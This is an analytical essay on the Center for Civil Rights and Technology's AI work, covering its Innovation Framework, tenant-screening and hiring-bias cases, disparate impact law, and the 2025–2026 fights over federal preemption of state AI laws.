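Multiplying the Framework's two figures suggests that about 32% of transcriptions contain something harmful. In the Koenecke study, about 0.4% of segments did. Part of the difference is length, since the model has many more chances to invent something in a long meeting than in a short clip. Even 0.4% could be dangerous across millions of medical visits, so the Framework's warning about using such tools in hospitals still makes sense.

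### General-purpose AI

The Framework favors AI built for one function. It says, without citing a source, that such systems typically perform better and more reliably than general-purpose ones. That claim is much weaker now that general-purpose models have improved. The Framework also says that a system with a narrow job carries fewer risks of misuse and unintended consequences, and this reason has held up better.

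The developer of a general-purpose agent in 2026 can't list everything customers will do with it, let alone test each use for discrimination. Customers are better placed to test because they choose a specific use. An employer that has an agent rank job applicants, for example, can compare the results by race and sex. The developer can still test common uses and forbid dangerous ones, but much of the testing shifts to the customer.

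The guidance is least complete on how developers and deployers should divide responsibility. The Framework says that they have "shared and distinct responsibilities," but leaves the exact nature and level of each side's responsibility to future projects. If one company's AI agent ranks applicants unfairly for another company, each could blame the other.

Keeping a person in charge of decisions, as the third value requires, is only a partial answer. The Framework's appendix describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even against one's own judgment, so someone who approves hundreds of an agent's rankings a day may be making few of the decisions themselves.

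### Adoption and the promised tools

No company appears to have announced that it follows the Framework. Tech Brew's *A new AI development framework puts civil rights first* described the Framework as an attempt to fill a gap left by the federal government's retreat from AI safety research, but didn't assess whether it would work.

The Framework promised tools to help companies put its values and pillars into practice. Besides a January 2026 open letter to technology companies, the main follow-up has been the Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *AI + Tenant Screening*, from March 2026, about software that checks rental applicants' credit, eviction and criminal records. *AI + Tenant Screening* says the Framework can help protect renters "if implemented," but contains no test or checklist for companies to use. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2026) also published a short version,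 which it describes as a resource for advocates.

Its best example is Mary Louis, a renter who had a housing voucher, a cosigner with a high credit score and a recommendation from her landlord of many years. SafeRent's software scored her too low, and she had to take a more expensive apartment. She and other renters sued, alleging that the software ignored vouchers, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million.

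Following the seventh pillar might have revealed this problem. SafeRent could have checked whether renters with vouchers paid their rent more reliably than their scores predicted, and landlords could have compared rejection rates for applicants with and without vouchers. But the mistake hurt Louis far more than the landlord, who could rent to someone else, and it was the lawsuit that gave SafeRent a financial reason to care about it.

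Other evidence in the tenant-screening document is weaker. Its claim that more than 90% of landlords require screening comes from a 2017 survey by TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells screening reports. The document also uses Mikhail Arroyo's case as an example of disparate impact. Arroyo, a disabled man, had his application fail because of a theft charge that had been dismissed, but one rejection can't show disparate impact, which is a difference between groups.

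The most practical advice for companies that use AI came from Charlotte Burrows, former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in the September 2026 essays by Akinwumi and colleagues, where she wrote for herself and not for the Center. She advised employers to work out what they need an AI tool for, involve their lawyers, and question the vendor before buying. Because vendors are unlikely to reveal much about how their products work, she also advised employers to evaluate the tools on their own data and keep monitoring them after deployment.

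## State laws, disparate impact and the Center's changing agenda

Before 2025 the Center mostly asked Congress for new protections, but in the spring of that year it also had to defend existing ones. In April, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact law as far as they could, and in May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

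### The ten-year freeze

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a national one, but the 2025 freeze in H.R. 1, a budget bill, came with no national rule. The freeze would have barred states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems. In June the Senate Commerce Committee changed the text so that states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money.

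The Leadership Conference led 59 other organizations in a letter asking the Senate to remove the freeze entirely. The signers included the NAACP, the ACLU, several unions and, as in the 2024 privacy dispute, AAJC and the Open Technology Institute.

Their best argument was that the freeze covered too much. Almost any computer program that helps make a decision could count as an "automated decision system," so the freeze might have blocked state civil rights and consumer protection laws as well as laws written for AI. The letter also gave examples of AI laws that the freeze would have stopped states from enforcing. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico require political ads to disclose the use of AI.

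Some of the letter's details are weaker. It says that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black, but seven cases are too few to compare error rates. A federal test cited in a footnote is much better evidence, because it found more false matches for Black and East Asian faces across many algorithms. The letter also overstates the freeze's reach when it says the freeze could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws," since a right to make a company delete your data, for instance, isn't obviously a regulation of AI.

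On June 30 the Leadership Conference sent senators two more letters. In one, Montoya-Boyer, then the Center's senior director, opposed a compromise by Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. The Leadership Conference warned that it would include the vote in its ratings of senators. In the other, it supported an amendment by Blackburn, who had switched sides, and Maria Cantwell. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the freeze, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025).

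Civil rights groups were only part of the opposition behind the 99–1 vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the coalition's letter alongside an objection from the conservative Heritage Foundation, which worried about the constitutional role of state legislatures. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected.

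### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of the freeze said it would prevent a patchwork of state regulations and called for one federal standard, Axios reported in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. The concern is serious, because a company that sells hiring software nationwide would rather follow one rule than fifty, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. But this is an argument for a national law, which the freeze didn't include.

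Opponents of state AI laws also say that civil rights law already covers discrimination by software, as Chamber of Progress argued in Colorado. The coalition partly agrees, writing in its letter that state civil rights laws already prohibit algorithmic discrimination. However, a freeze this broad might have stopped states from enforcing those laws. Existing law also does little to inform people that they were judged by an algorithm. Solomon and Frerick (2025) write in *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* that Colorado's 2024 law would have given people this notice, along with information to contest the decision.

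Many opponents of preemption want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a June 2026 letter posted by Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, a coalition asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." Employment law already works this way. Federal law bans disparate impact in hiring, and states such as California and Illinois have bans of their own.

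A federal floor wouldn't give companies the uniformity they want, because each state could still add its own requirements. That drawback seems acceptable while Congress has passed no AI discrimination law, but it would be harder to justify if Congress passed a strong one.

### Preemption after the Senate vote

On September 18, 2025, Montoya-Boyer wrote to a House subcommittee considering preemption. She signed as vice president, so she had succeeded Bagchi by then, earlier than her 2026 biography suggests. In the letter, the Leadership Conference asked for federal rules requiring companies to assess AI systems used for important decisions, tell people when AI affects them, offer recourse, protect personal data and undergo independent audits.

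In November, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. That month, the Center started a petition against a ban on state and local AI laws. Maya Wiley called the order's exceptions "hollow carveouts" in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, and said she couldn't support a ban on local protections without federal safeguards.

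The order also targeted state disparate impact rules, suggesting that they might conflict with the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The theory is that a state might force a company to change an AI system's truthful outputs to avoid a disparity. Frazier (2025), in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights*, called the reasoning convoluted. That reasoning fits the SafeRent case badly, because accounting for renters' vouchers would have made the scores more accurate.

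The next big attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Montoya-Boyer said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the preemption.

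The draft's preemption covered laws on developing AI, so states might still have regulated the employers and landlords who use it. But regulating users would not have been enough in a case like SafeRent's, where the mistake was in the developer's scoring formula. Some people who liked the draft's safety rules also disliked its preemption. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but judged it harmful overall because of the preemption.

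In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) ties this restriction to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules for deployers, so it threatens civil rights law much less than the 2025 freeze did.

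By early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption," which would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help the proposal. Deciding which state laws are "more protective" could still be hard when one state requires testing and another requires disclosure.

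Colorado weakened its 2024 law in May 2026, when the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled yet. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removes many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, but companies were already pressing legislators to change the law.

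### How software discriminates without intent

Solomon and Frerick called the freeze and the federal retreat from disparate impact a "one-two punch." With federal agencies no longer enforcing the doctrine, states were the main government enforcers left, and the freeze could have stopped them too. (Solomon directs the National Institute for Workers' Rights, which signed the coalition's letter.)

The Center's main response to the retreat is The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate*, published in January 2026. In it, Chiraag Bains, who worked on AI and equity in the Biden administration, argues that laws against disparate treatment don't suit AI, because most developers don't set out to discriminate.

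Software can discriminate by using a ZIP code as a stand-in for race, and it can also reproduce prejudice in the labels on its training data. In one study that Bains cites, the people labeling tweets disproportionately marked posts in Black vernacular English as offensive. Moderation software trained on those labels flagged such posts too often.

The lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows why the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact matters. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection came within an hour, and another was for a job he was already doing as a contractor at the same company. In July 2024 a judge dismissed his disparate treatment claim for lack of evidence of intent, but let his disparate impact claims continue. A year later the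 judge ordered Workday to list the employers that had turned on certain AI screening features.

None of this proves that Workday discriminated. But a lawsuit that survives its first stage can force a company to hand over data, which partly solves the problem for Bagchi's applicant with the 3 a.m. rejection email, who has none.

Under federal employment law, a disparate impact case has three steps:

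1. The worker shows that a practice causes a statistically significant disparity, usually one with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The comparison is with qualified people available for the job, not the whole population.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job.
3. The worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less harm to the group.

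The third step is especially important for software because developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. Bains argues that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to look for a fairer model.

Upstart, an AI lending company, is a harder case. After a complaint about its student loans, it appointed an outside monitor, who found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates even though it didn't use proxies for race. The monitor also found ways to shrink the gap. Upstart adopted the monitor's advice on testing but refused to change the model because that would make it less accurate. The monitor thought that the lost accuracy was too small to matter in practice and that a court would require the change.

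No court decided that question, so it is unclear how much accuracy a lender must give up. In April 2025 Upstart's chief executive said in Axios' *The latest blow to civil rights in the workplace* (2025) that the company had "state-of-the-art fairness testing" and didn't expect Trump's order to change it. That may be true, but a company can test a model carefully and still keep using it unchanged.

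Bains also claims that companies using biased AI "will be outcompeted." If that happened reliably, disparate impact law would be much less necessary.

### The federal retreat and the objection about quotas

Trump's April 2025 order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions based on the doctrine. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on fair lending. In December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organizations that receive federal money, without asking for public comment first.

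These changes matter most where only the government can sue. People can still bring their own disparate impact cases in employment and housing, but a 2001 Supreme Court decision bars them from doing so under the rules for recipients of federal money. If a federally funded program used biased software, the Justice Department's change could leave someone with no disparate impact claim under those rules.

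States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts, which had alleged that Earnest's AI disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic applicants or offered them worse terms. Earnest also agreed to test its models for disparate impact.

The main objection to the doctrine is that it pushes companies toward quotas. Trump's order said the doctrine "all but requires" companies to consider race and engage in "racial balancing," according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar argument in the 2009 case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost all the top scorers were white, none were Black, and the city feared a disparate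 impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed.

Bains replies that the law doesn't require equal results. A disparity has to be substantial, and employers can keep a practice that their business needs. Employment law explicitly bans quotas, and they make little sense for many uses of AI, such as estimating a house's value or detecting cancer. Bains also points out that the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing in 2015.

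This answer is good on what the law requires but weaker on how frightened employers behave. New Haven threw out its exam even though it didn't have to. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits might adjust its numbers by race instead of proving that its test is job-related, even though the adjustment could itself be illegal.

A company using AI has a better option than New Haven had. It can test the software and choose a fairer model before using it on real applicants, so nobody loses a promotion they have already earned. This doesn't fully answer Scalia's objection, since someone still has to look at results by race to choose the model, but it is very different from reserving jobs for each group.

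### Letters and petitions to companies

While Bagchi was vice president, the Leadership Conference released a letter in June 2024 demanding that technology companies protect voters from disinformation. A petition about Meta followed in March 2025, and a letter to Meta on content moderation followed in May, according to The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program and loosen its rules on hate speech. The Center also sent comments to the FTC, which was asking the public about roughly the opposite complaint, "tech censorship."

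In January 2026, under Montoya-Boyer, the campaign widened to the whole industry with an open letter to technology companies and a petition titled "Put People Before Politics and Profit." Petitions make sense against Meta, which needs the public to keep using its products, but they are less likely to influence a company like SafeRent, whose customers are landlords.

The September 2026 Snapshot, *Our Tech, Our Future*, combines an appeal to companies with essays from other advocates. In her opening letter, Montoya-Boyer claims that civil rights help companies grow. She also warns that companies must earn trust by proving their products safe and fair, and that civil rights advocates will remember the decisions companies make now. She doesn't specify the reward for companies or the penalty she hints at.

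Montoya-Boyer also wrote the closing essay, "Bots and Ballot Boxes," on what technology means for voters and democracy. Six guests wrote the others. Damon Hewitt defends state law as a way to hold technology companies accountable, and John Yang, Bagchi's former boss, writes about immigration enforcement and mass surveillance. Maria Town writes about disability, Michael Akinwumi about data centers, and Juan Proaño about the civil rights of Latinos. Charlotte Burrows warns that wearable AI devices at work could reveal a disability and violate federal law.

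According to a note in Akinwumi and colleagues, the authors' opinions are their own and don't reflect the Center's positions unless otherwise noted. The note makes no exception for Montoya-Boyer's essay, though she writes on the Center's behalf in her letter.

### The July 2026 letter to House Democrats

The fullest recent list of what the coalition wants is in a letter of July 16, 2026, to the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Thirty organizations signed it, including the Leadership Conference. They asked for:

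- disparate impact liability for both developers and deployers of AI
- mandatory bias testing, including independent audits
- limits on how much personal data companies collect and how long they keep it
- enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general, plus a private right of action
- money for job training and AI literacy
- no preemption of state law

The Leadership Conference and its allies argued that requiring proof of intent would reward companies for not knowing what their systems do. This is one of their strongest points, because a developer that never tests for racial disparities has less incriminating evidence in its files than one that tests and finds a problem.

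But the letter also says that companies that fail to make their systems safe should be accountable for "any harm" they cause. Disparate impact law is narrower, because it allows harm if a legitimate business need justifies it and no better alternative would avoid it. The looser wording makes it easier for opponents to say the coalition wants to punish every difference in outcomes.

The request for no preemption is also stricter than Trahan's floor, which would override weaker state laws. The groups could probably accept a federal minimum that left all state laws in place, but the letter doesn't discuss one.

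### Broadband

The Center has recently given broadband much less attention than AI. It says more than 24 million people in the United States lack access to quality broadband. It has campaigned for the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal internet subsidy that ran out of money in 2024, and its allied task force wrote to a congressional group about the Universal Service Fund in September 2025. Bagchi had already worked on affordable access at AAJC. The 2025 freeze would have required states to give up AI laws to get broadband money, so the Center's goal of expanding access conflicted with its work on AI.

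### What changed after Bagchi

In 2024 the Center listed its three areas as AI and privacy, voting and platform accountability, and broadband access. In 2025 it renamed the second "industry accountability." The new label also covers the Innovation Framework and the work on tenant screening. The change doesn't show that the Center gave up on voting, because its website still lists hate speech and election disinformation under the new label. The September 2026 Snapshot used the older wording again, perhaps because someone copied the description from an earlier issue.

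The change of leadership doesn't explain much of the change in substance either. Bias testing, limits on data and the right to sue were already demands in the 2024 privacy dispute, and they are still on the July 2026 list. The Meta petition, the Meta letter and the Innovation Framework date from Bagchi's tenure, and the documents from September 2025 onward date from Montoya-Boyer's. The coalition's June 2025 letter against the freeze came close to the handover and names neither leader.

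The Center shifted toward defending state laws and disparate impact after Trump's order and the House vote. Both came before Montoya-Boyer became vice president, and any successor to Bagchi would probably have had to respond to them.

The requests for job training are the most likely sign of her own influence, since she had spent much of her career on economic policy. But the labor federation AFL-CIO and other unions signed the July letter, and they had their own reasons to ask for training.
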